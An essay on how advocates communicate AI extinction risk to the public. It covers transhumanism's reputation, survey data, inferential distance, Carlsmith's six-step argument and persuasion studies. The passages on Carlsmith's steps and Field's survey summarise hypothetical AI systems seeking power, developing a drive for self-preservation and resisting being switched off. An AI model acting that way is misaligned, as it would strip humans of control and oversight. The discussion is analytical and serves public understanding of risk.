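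Democrats and Republicans differ more over government regulation than over the technology itself. If brain chips became common, 64% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic would worry more that regulation would not go far enough, while 62% of Republicans and people who lean Republican would worry more that it would go too far. A religious conservative may therefore be repelled by the technology and still oppose the agency that would restrict it.

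Familiarity has a less predictable effect. Among people who had heard at least a little about robotic exoskeletons, 48% thought them good for society and 23% bad. Among those who had heard nothing, 22% thought them good and 26% bad, and most were unsure. Familiarity hardly improved opinions of brain chips. Among people who had heard of them, 55% called the idea bad and 19% good. Pew Research Center also warns against assuming that familiarity leads to acceptance, since people who knew most about social media companies' algorithms for detecting false information were more negative than those who knew a little. Enthusiasts also seek out news about things they like, so learning about exoskeletons may have done little to make people favor them.

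### How did the ideas reach the public?

Transhumanist ideas are older than the computer. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who wondered whether medicine might one day leave accidents and a very slow decline as the only causes of death. The biologist Julian Huxley published the essay "Transhumanism" in 1957. The idea of the singularity came from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, who set it out in a 1993 essay. Centauri Dreams quotes his later remark that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

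The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a date for the idea and predicted a good outcome. In his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, and in lectures for years afterwards, he predicted that people would fuse their minds with superintelligent machines. He expected many people now alive to reach what Scientific American calls "a cybernetic immortality".

Ray Kurzweil was the keynote speaker at the first Singularity Summit, a free public event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The university's Symbolic Systems Program and the Singularity Institute announced it in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). A San Francisco Chronicle preview, whose opening the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that smarter-than-human machines could turn out very well or very badly. Newspaper readers could find this warning alongside Kurzweil's promises.

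The Summits continued every year until 2012. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets* (Bailey, 2007) reported that about 600 people met in San Francisco to consider that question, or whether a machine might instead turn the whole Earth and everyone on it into computing material. *Calling all transhumanists*, a preview of the 2009 event in New York, put the previous year's attendance at 1,000 and likened the singularity to the fundamentalist Christian Rapture. In 2010, The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* asked whether such visionaries were leading everyone to a "nerdocalypse".

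By 2012 the promises were getting far more attention than the warning. Mic's *Human Immortality* reported that the speakers foresaw a world without death, poverty or violence, in which human and machine intelligence would fuse. A remark that "friendly" AI was the key to saving the world came last in a series of quotations.

The institute had largely chosen these associations. *The Singularity Wars*, a later history on LessWrong, describes the Summit as the institute's "premier PR mechanism" and a way to borrow credibility from famous speakers. But it also says the event was always off-topic, because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. One commenter found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who didn't really agree with it. The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University at the end of 2012.

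An audience of a thousand cannot have shaped national opinion directly, and press coverage doesn't seem to have made the public very familiar with the ideas. In 2021 only 5% of Americans had heard a lot about brain chips for enhancement, and in 2025 two-thirds of the Swiss respondents had not heard of the devices in their survey. Films and novels probably reached far more people. Members of Pew's 2016 focus groups feared a slide towards "superhumans" and human "robots". These images seem closer to films than to Kurzweil's ideas, although nobody traced their source.

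Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, may have added to the movement's reputation for oddness. Max More, who spoke at the first Summit, later ran the cryonics organisation Alcor. Pew did not ask about cryonics in either survey.

Today the best-known promoters are billionaires. Peter Thiel, who made his fortune with PayPal, spoke at several Summits and gave the Singularity Institute a six-figure sum. As Frascaria and colleagues note, Elon Musk presents his brain-implant company Neuralink as a way to let humans process more information in the long run, and Mark Zuckerberg has speculated that people without devices such as AI glasses will be at a disadvantage. Both men also run companies that build AI, so even people who have never heard of the Summits can easily associate implants and AI with billionaires.

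### Is a posthuman future worth saving?

The best-known hostile reading of transhumanist ideas comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Extropianism was an optimistic early form of transhumanism, and cosmists look forward to humans or their successors spreading through space.

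Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and motivate the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. In their view, racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. Gebru also told TIME that talk of sentient machines helps to hide the poorly paid workers the industry depends on.

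On this account, warning about extinction is part of the sales pitch. About a quarter of Americans hold a simpler version of this view, regarding AI leaders' warnings as marketing.

Transhumanism does have historical ties to eugenics, since Huxley, who named it, was a prominent eugenicist. But those origins don't show what transhumanists want now. The old eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, while transhumanists, at least officially, want individuals to choose for themselves. A defender of Gebru and Torres could answer that a choice only the rich can afford may have similar results. That is a fair worry, but it is an argument about inequality and doesn't depend on where transhumanism came from.

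The acronym also groups people who are racing to build AGI with people who want a law to stop them. The charge of evading accountability is much stronger against a company that warns of extinction while training its next model than against PauseAI. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols, instead of AGI, which many campaigners against extinction could endorse in full.

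Religious critics object to the goal of transhumanism itself. The Baptist theologian Albert Mohler wrote *Listening to the Transhumanists* after a conference on human enhancement at Stanford, held in the same month as the first Summit. He repeated the bioethicist Wesley J. Smith's remark that attending such a conference was like wandering into a Salvador Dalí painting. *Better Than Human*, in the Christian magazine Salvo, goes further and says that in practice the singularity "looks eerily like the extinction of the human species".

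That remark is a serious problem for a full-worldview message. An advocate might say that AI must not kill us because our descendants could become immortal software. The advocate may see extinction and becoming software as opposite outcomes, but to a reader who believes that God made the human body for a reason, both are ways of losing humanity, and the advocate is asking for help in choosing between them. Someone who expects eternal life may also care less about billions of extra years in this one.

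Religious opinion is not uniform, though. Some members of Pew's 2016 focus groups argued that God intended humans to make the most of their abilities. A campaigner can also ask a congregation to protect its grandchildren without talking about settling other galaxies.

The populist objection is that the rich will be enhanced and everyone else will be left behind. In 2016, 73% of Americans thought brain chips would increase inequality because at first only the wealthy could obtain them. Fight Aging!'s *Surveying Views on Enhancement Technologies, such as Longevity Therapies* (2016) quotes a similar result from an earlier Pew poll, in which two-thirds expected only the wealthy to have access to radical life extension. On the left, CounterPunch (2010) mocked that year's Summit as a celebration of the coming "technorapture", yet judged it politically more important than conservative broadcaster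 Glenn Beck's mass rally in Washington. Advocates can answer that they want to restrain the companies developing these technologies, which is more convincing from a group that doesn't take billionaires' money.

### Do these attitudes spill over onto warnings about AI?

Transhumanist views can damage a warning about AI only if listeners dislike them, know that the speaker holds them, and trust the warning less as a result. Good surveys have measured only the dislike, which is strong for brain chips and quite weak for longer life. Most ordinary listeners probably don't know what AI safety advocates think about immortality, since so few people are familiar even with the technologies, but this is a guess.

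The evidence for a loss of trust is anecdotal. Journalists did make fun of the Summits, but those events were about the singularity, so this shows little about how readers would have received a plain warning from a computer scientist. The coverage fits another explanation at least as well, that immortality was the better story and took up the space in the articles. An institute with that problem would need to change its speakers, but its members could keep their beliefs.

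Some evidence suggests that the association with transhumanism hasn't greatly reduced public concern about AI. Most Americans now express some concern that AI could threaten human survival, although many of the people who have warned them longest are transhumanists. Perhaps even more would be concerned without that association, but it hasn't prevented a majority from being concerned. Age differences in attitudes toward human enhancement also don't neatly match those in attitudes toward AI. Adults under 30 were more open than older adults to several enhancements in 2021, but in 2026 they were also the most likely to say that AI was developing too fast.

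Dislike of transhumanism could even help advocates. Someone who thinks a brain chip crosses a line humans should not cross may think the same of a machine cleverer than any human, and want it banned. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, written by a supporter of life extension, also argues for open extremism, on the grounds that an outrageous but defensible claim moves the middle ground and widens the range of ideas people consider reasonable. The post contains no measurements, so this argument is no better supported than the fear it contradicts.

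No published experiment appears to isolate the effect, though one would be fairly easy to run. Every participant would read the same short warning about AI from the same invented scientist, with the same credentials, and researchers would randomly vary only what else participants read:

- nothing further;
- a line in the scientist's biography about an odd but irrelevant belief, for instance that Shakespeare didn't write the plays;
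- a line saying that the scientist hopes to live for centuries by merging with machines;
- the same hope inside the warning, as the reason why extinction would be so bad.

The Shakespeare version is needed to distinguish a penalty for transhumanism from a penalty for being odd. Comparing the last two versions would show whether an advocate's private views do harm in themselves or only when used as an argument. Participants would rate the danger and the scientist's honesty, say whether they support a particular law, rank AI against other problems, and decide whether to write to a legislator. Researchers should measure religious commitment beforehand, since Pew's results give good reason to expect believers to react differently.

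To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for a law that about half the public favours, a survey needs roughly 1,600 people for each version. Detecting an equally large difference between how religious and irreligious readers react takes about four times as many. That would be expensive for a survey, but the cost is modest for a movement that has argued about the question for twenty years.

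## Why is the argument hard to convey to a newcomer?

Even an advocate who doesn't mention immortality or brain implants has a lot to explain. Someone who has only used a chatbot to write emails must take in several unfamiliar ideas before "AI could kill everyone" sounds like a conclusion rather than a film plot. Members of the rationality community call this gap inferential distance, which LessWrong defines as the number of steps or concepts a person needs before you can get the point across.

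### Why do explainers stop too soon?

Yudkowsky set out the idea in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. Hunter-gatherers, he writes, lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why people should drink water. In such a band, anyone who made a claim without obvious support was a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks people still expect explanations to be that short, even though modern sciences reach conclusions a hundred steps away from common knowledge.

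The usual mistake is to explain only the last step of the argument. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists learn to value simplicity. Most other people find the remark mildly interesting at best, because they would first need to hear why a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. An AI advocate makes the same mistake by telling a newcomer that a superintelligent machine would stop people from switching it off, when the newcomer doesn't yet believe that a machine can have goals.

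Yudkowsky recommends starting from something the listener already accepts and adding each step in order. The speaker shouldn't treat any point as decisive until the listener has reason to see it that way. Yudkowsky also advises against hinting at how far the listener is from understanding the argument, because this sounds condescending.

He cites no evidence for the evolutionary story, in which our ancestors took every unsupported claim for a lie. One commenter objected that every society has had people who claimed esoteric knowledge, and that others have often believed them. The story is best treated as a guess, but the advice doesn't depend on it. Psychologists have directly tested a similar failing called the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something overestimate how many others know it.

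*Music Monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019) recounts the best-known demonstration, a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford. Some participants tapped out well-known songs with their fingers while others tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to name half of the songs, but they named 3 out of 120. This is an extreme case, since tapping leaves out the melody, which the tapper can hear in her head.

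In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) ran an experiment closer to an advocate's situation. They asked 131 students 40 trivia questions, told them the answers, and had them estimate how many people would know each answer without studying it. The students went through the same questions three times. As they learned the answers, their estimates got worse on average, and they became less able to tell which questions other people would find hard. An advocate who has explained AI risk for ten years may therefore be a poor judge of which step of the argument loses the audience.

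Trying to correct for the bias doesn't seem to help much. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which neither warnings nor rewards reduced it. In their own experiments, getting people to rely less on their own knowledge didn't make their estimates of difficulty more accurate, because people who already know an answer can't use their own struggle to find it as a clue, and that is the best clue to its difficulty. An advocate would probably do better to try an explanation on a few newcomers and ask where they got lost.

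Memory can mislead advocates too. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which people estimated the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's planned visit to the Soviet Union. Once they knew what had happened, they remembered their estimates as closer to the actual results than they had been. Advocates may likewise remember the argument convincing them faster than it did.

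The curse of knowledge is weaker in some tasks than early studies suggested, including one in which adults predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* records a failed replication of the same finding. But *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports an effect of 0.46 standard deviations on the raw data, almost the same as the original 0.47, though a different analysis gave 0.33. These doubts apply less to the trivia experiments, in which people directly estimated what others know.

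### How many steps are there?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the argument for catastrophe in six steps. In plainer words, they are:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
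2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, which Carlsmith puts at more than a trillion dollars.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
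6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Most newcomers need one more idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence, to see why a machine without malice would seek power. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all try to get them.

Carlsmith's six premises are one way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates them and separately lists the claim that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are still in training.

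Suppose a listener finds each of the six steps 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. So she can find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. She would have to find each step about 89% likely to give the conclusion even odds.

A 26% chance that humanity permanently loses power is still terrifying. Carlsmith estimated about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later, and he called the danger "disturbingly substantive". An advocate who wants support for safety laws doesn't need to convince people that the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 50%.

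The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates is correct even if the steps aren't independent. Most listeners won't make that assumption unless someone asks them to. A listener may doubt that AI systems will ever seek power because she doubts that anyone will build systems that make plans. Once she supposes that companies have built such systems and don't know how to control them, she may find power-seeking very likely. If she multiplies her original estimates instead, she counts the same doubt more than once.

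A similar mistake is possible with a whole audience. If 80% of people accept each of the six steps, the share who accept all six could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the same fifth of the audience rejected every step, and zero if everyone rejected at least one. It would be 26% only if accepting one step made a person no more or less likely to accept the others.

In practice, people who accept one step of the argument tend to be much more likely to accept the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch off a system that misbehaved, and considered the risks overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop its own drive for self-preservation. If half the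 people in an audience each have a 95% chance of accepting each step, and the other half a 65% chance, the average for each step is still 80%, but about 41% of the audience will accept all six.

More than one argument can also lead to the same conclusion. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that events might move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices. If a listener gives each of two independent routes a 26% chance, she should put the chance of at least one at 46%, or 60% with three routes. But AI Impacts points out that its arguments often rely on the same evidence or describe the same scenario in different terms, so these totals are too high.

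Splitting an argument into more steps can also make its conclusion look unlikely. Twelve steps with an 80% chance each multiply to about 7%, even though the danger hasn't changed. An advocate could do the same to the hopeful view, which requires developers to notice the problem in time, agree to fix it, find a solution that works, and get every competitor to adopt it.

### Which steps do people reject?

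In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, then sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. Field instead asked experts to rate their agreement with objections he had already written. The table matches both sets of objections to Carlsmith's steps.

| Step | Objection | Share of the 342 who gave it (Rethink Priorities) | Similar objection and share of experts who agreed (Field) |
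|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible by 2070 | AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 42%: human-beating AI is too far away to worry about |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | No matching question |
| Some systems will seek power | AI isn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | 37%: future AIs will be tools without goals |
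| Humanity permanently loses power | AI has no body | 0.6% | 35%: people can always switch it off |

The two columns of figures aren't comparable, because people agree with far more objections than they think of unprompted. Many machine learning experts are new to this argument, though they aren't ordinary newcomers. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

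The most common reason in the Rethink Priorities survey, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. It isn't in the table because it doesn't correspond to any step. People who gave this reason often mentioned climate change, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The statement prompted such comparisons by naming nuclear war and pandemics. These people might accept that AI is dangerous and still rank it below other problems, and some of them might support a law to make it safer. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%).

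Another 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, many without explaining why. Some of them worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens.

A missing step is easiest to see in answers about control and capability. Several people thought AI could only do what humans programmed it to do. Others thought it couldn't be dangerous without consciousness or emotions, and others thought it would need a body. These three groups make up about 14% of those who disagreed, or less if some people gave more than one of these reasons. Someone who understands how developers train these systems might still think AI is safe, but would need a better reason. A few people in the control group expected regulation to keep AI safe, which is a prediction and not a misunderstanding.

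The "not yet" objection is harder to classify as an oversight or a considered disagreement. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people went straight from the weakness of current AI to the conclusion that nobody needs to worry now. They may have overlooked how long preparation takes, or considered it and decided that there would be plenty of time. In 2023 one respondent complained that Siri couldn't take down his text messages reliably. An advocate today can answer that complaint much more easily than the belief that governments will react in time.

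Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction, a reaction advocates often fear. All these figures come from an online sample that Rethink Priorities didn't weight to match the population. People also don't always know their own reasons, so someone who simply finds the subject unpleasant may write that climate change is more urgent.

So most of the people who disagreed didn't show, in the sentence or two they gave, that they had missed a step. Explaining the argument better might persuade those who think AI only follows its programming, but it would do little to persuade people who rank other dangers higher. Even listeners who follow every step may remain unconvinced. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives.

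### Does a longer explanation work better?

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested very short explanations in what AI Impacts' September 2024 report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls a "small and scrappy poll". In four surveys, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and then estimated the chance again.

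In the main survey of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate as before, 20% (about 100 people) raised theirs, and 15% (about 75) lowered theirs. Estimates rose by about 1.3% on average. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap this large between the two groups would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Other results also suggest that much of the change in estimates was noise. One of the eleven texts was a control that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument about the danger 4 out of 5 and then lowered his estimate from 26% to zero. Estimates also changed more when people answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

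Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first small survey, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people moved down while only 7 moved up. An advocate who gives both sides in a few lines may therefore leave listeners less worried than before. Grace and Young didn't test whether answering the objections would fix this, though one reader suggested trying it.

Field gave his experts more to read, but still less than five minutes' worth. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI might pursue the wrong goals, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each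 text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect and can rule out little except a large one.

The Harvard event in March 2026 lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections that colleagues had suggested, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was reporting on the success of his own talk.

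The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the effect look bigger than it was. The 89 respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

The detailed figures show how much more newcomers moved than people who knew the subject:

- Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine moved up and nobody moved down. Their average rose by 12 points.
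- Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up and 3% moved down, for an average rise of 3 points.
- Of the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody moved up and two moved down.

People who knew the subject well seem to have had room to raise their estimates, since these weren't significantly higher than other people's before the event. Perhaps they had already heard the arguments. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have found Kestin's objections persuasive, but two people are too few to tell.

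These results don't establish that an hour with an advocate adds 12 points to a newcomer's estimate. The audience chose to attend, and 93% agreed with the extinction statement before the event. Only one of the 89 respondents had heard nothing about the subject. There was no control group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. About half of the roughly 180 attendees aren't in the results because they didn't complete both surveys. The organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well feel that they had known very little.

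Across the three studies, the effect grows with the time spent explaining. That fits what Yudkowsky would predict, but the audiences and the questions differed so much that the pattern could be a coincidence. A fair test would randomly assign people who know nothing about the subject to a one-paragraph explanation, an hour-long explanation, or an hour spent on something else. Researchers would need to ask them again some weeks later, because agreement at the end of a talk can wear off.

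Even if spending an hour with someone works, a campaign can't do that for every voter. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* announces a chatbot meant to get round this by answering each person's own objections. Unlike a leaflet, it can ask where someone got stuck. A commenter asked whether the same method could turn people against vaccines. The developer replied that the bot works because its arguments are valid, but admitted that someone might alter its instructions to argue for false claims. For that reason, the developer shares the instructions with only a few organisations.

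### Is disagreement only ignorance?

Advocates can use inferential distance as an excuse. If a listener still disagrees after a long explanation, an advocate can always claim that the listener missed a step, so no disagreement can ever count against the argument. Yudkowsky's example makes this excuse easier, because the biologist in it is right about evolution and only has to explain it. A commenter pointed out that a creationist may fully understand the biologist and still disagree.

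Field's results could easily encourage the same habit. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, and he suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation was weak (-0.23), and the causation may run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI safety fellowship.

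Some of the sceptics in the survey clearly knew the arguments and rejected them. One objected that forecasters were extending a trend line as if nothing could stop it, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. Another thought the real danger was slow damage to society, through inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world, rather than a rogue machine. Even someone who understands all six of Carlsmith's steps will put the chance of catastrophe below 2% if they give each step a 50% chance.

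It can also be sensible to reject an argument one can't follow. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that most people can't tell whether an argument with many unfamiliar steps is sound or humbug. If they believed everyone who claimed special knowledge, they would often be fooled.

The best reply is that, under Yudkowsky's advice, the speaker must find out what the listener already accepts and supply the missing steps. Once those steps are explicit, the listener can point to the one she rejects. Advocates can also check whether she understands the argument by asking her to state it in her own words. If she states it accurately and still disagrees, they should answer her objection instead of explaining the argument again.

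Advocates may need to learn more about the technology before they can explain the argument. In Field's survey, the people most worried about AI knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. When an engineer tells an advocate that current models have no goals of their own, the gap in understanding may be the advocate's rather than the engineer's.

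## Should a campaign argue for one concern or for a whole worldview?

Many advocates came to the argument about AI through a much broader worldview, and they disagree about how much of that worldview to present to the public. The argument about AI already takes a long time to explain without it. The case for keeping to one danger and one remedy goes back at least to 2010, when a graduate student in mathematics accused the Singularity Institute of making extinction more likely by the way its staff talked.

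### Can a poor advocate raise the risk?

The student's essay, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), starts from the premise that a listener who hears an unbelievable claim loses confidence in the claim, then in the speaker, then in whatever else she knows the speaker supports. On this view, if the speaker supports work on existential risk, she becomes less willing to think about the subject than if she had never heard of him. People who never heard the claim also avoid the subject, because they don't want to be associated with cranks. This can happen even if the claim is true. If enough listeners react this way, the advocate has increased the danger he set out to reduce.

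The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him, which had nothing to do with immortality or brain implants. Yudkowsky had said that one colleague would take over responsibility for getting the planet to safety, and another would have the job of recognising a second Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners could easily hear this as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. They couldn't check it, and people are quick to distrust anyone who seems to be grabbing status. The student had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible.

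The essay only partly supports a single-concern message. The student objected to claims that listeners can't check, and a full-worldview message usually contains many of these. But an advocate could drop every mention of the far future and still boast, or could describe a very strange worldview modestly.

The student concluded that donations to the Institute did more harm than good, and urged donors to withhold money until its staff took more care. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, accepted that the Institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was positive. They disagreed about how many people the Institute had attracted to the subject and how many it had put off, but neither had measured anything. The people it attracted were easy to see because they came to the Summits and wrote on LessWrong, while those who quietly decided that the subject was for cranks left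 no trace. People inside the Institute would therefore have tended to feel optimistic whether or not they were right.

Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, gave a harsher reply, as the student understood it: anyone whom such remarks could put off was too irrational to be worth having. The student admitted that this might misrepresent Vassar and invited him to correct it. That attitude might suit a research group that wants a dozen colleagues, but not a campaign for a law.

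It also seems wrong about who was put off. The first commenter under the essay had read Yudkowsky's writing, accepted much of the argument, and come to think that people should take technological risks much more seriously. But the commenter kept noticing "red flags" on LessWrong and, after an ugly public quarrel there, wondered whether to be associated with the site at all.

The student soon had second thoughts and wrote *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010), which lists eight mistakes in the essay and its sequels. Long conversations with Shulman had corrected several of the student's misconceptions about what the Institute did. The student had also made the mistake the essay described, by announcing very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons, which looked absurd to the people who needed persuading. A needless comparison with charities in developing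 countries made readers suspect that the real aim was to divert donations.

In a note added in February 2014, the student wrote that the essay had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The student still considered the concerns legitimate, but less important than they had seemed, and said they no longer applied to MIRI. This withdrew much of the charge against one organisation, but not the account of how listeners react, which is plausible but rests on anecdotes.

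### Do advocates have a fixed stock of weirdness?

Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, described the same worry in terms of a limited budget for odd opinions. Wildeford, whose surname was then Hurford, was writing for effective altruists, many of whom held several unusual opinions. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that this person would do better to push only one of these. An odd opinion makes people take a speaker's other opinions less seriously, but an advocate who seems normal in most ways can make one odd opinion seem more normal.

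Wildeford applied the idea to appearance, since punk clothes also use up some of a vegan campaigner's credit with an audience. He applied it to organisations too, suggesting that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, might leave AI risk to MIRI. (80,000 Hours instead shifted its focus towards advanced AI in 2025.) He didn't think his evidence was strong, and he asked for market research on how odd people found each belief.

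A commenter told him that social psychologists already had a term for this, idiosyncrasy credits. Edwin Hollander, the psychologist who introduced the term in 1958, meant the credit that members of a group earn by being competent and following its norms, and can later use to depart from those norms. Hollander's idea differs in two ways that matter to a campaign. People can earn more credit, and they earn it from a particular group. Yudkowsky had plenty on LessWrong but very little among the mathematicians the student knew.

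Wildeford's version fits a short encounter with strangers, such as a television interview, in which a speaker has no time to earn trust. Hollander's fits lobbying better. A campaigner who has spent two years doing useful work on ordinary technology bills can probably bring up the risk of extinction with a committee's staff and keep their respect, but one who brings it up at the first meeting may not be invited back.

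Readers also objected to the idea of a fixed stock on other grounds. One argued that odd beliefs attract some of the people who matter most to a new cause. Peter Thiel, for example, likes to ask people what they believe that almost nobody else does, and a speaker with no answer would bore him. How odd an advocate can safely seem depends on whose attention the advocate wants. Wildeford replied that his advice was for ordinary people talking to their friends, and that famous people could get away with more because of what they had already achieved.

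Adding more odd opinions may also do little further harm if the same people dislike all of them, because the first opinion has already driven those people away. Some odd opinions even make others easier to understand. Cryonics sounds less absurd from someone who also explains that computers might one day run a copy of a human mind, because freezing a brain then has an obvious purpose. An advocate whose opinions are unrelated gets neither benefit. Warning about AI and promoting an unusual sleep schedule, for instance, would probably annoy two different sets of people.

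The word "weird" also covers several different judgments. A listener may find an advocate unserious, dishonest or unfamiliar, and dressing better helps only with the first. Advocates also don't all start with the same number of "weirdness points". One commenter, who had always seemed odd to others for reasons largely beyond the commenter's control, found the idea of weirdness points distressing because every social misstep now seemed to harm the movement as well. The commenter became more anxious and less willing to do anything.

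By 2022 Wildeford had partly changed his mind. He thought that effective altruism now had enough credibility to stay weird, and that its oddness had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was no longer sure that his post had done more good than harm. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and the movement lost much of its credibility for reasons that had little to do with how strange its ideas sounded.

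### Does anyone need longtermism to fear extinction?

A more specific dispute arose the same year over how effective altruists introduced newcomers to AI risk. They often began with the idea of doing as much good as possible, went on to the moral importance of people in the distant future, and only then reached the technologies that might prevent those people from existing. Critics within the movement thought this made a simple warning needlessly difficult.

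*“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2031 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2052. If it goes wrong, it could kill people who are now under about 50, along with everyone they know. A person can care about that without deciding what she owes to people living in the year 30,000. Warning about this danger directly also leads to a more useful argument, because a sceptic will ask whether AI is likely to kill us soon rather than whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions over 28,000 years.

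Alexander also looked for a case where caring about the distant future would change a decision. Suppose a donor could either save a billion people from poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice does as much good as saving 100 million lives. A donor who counts only people alive today will be indifferent, while one who also counts later generations will choose to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent the option of ending poverty with certainty to make the numbers balance, and he thought real donors would almost never face such a choice.

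Two months earlier, Nanda's *Post 45* (2022) had made a similar case for a shorter introduction to effective altruism. Nanda works on AI safety, doubts that morality is only about adding up welfare, and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. He argued that two claims were enough to support most of the movement's advice: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He called both claims "really weird" and wanted advocates to spend their time defending them, because each additional claim could lose the listener. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* made the same argument for general readers.

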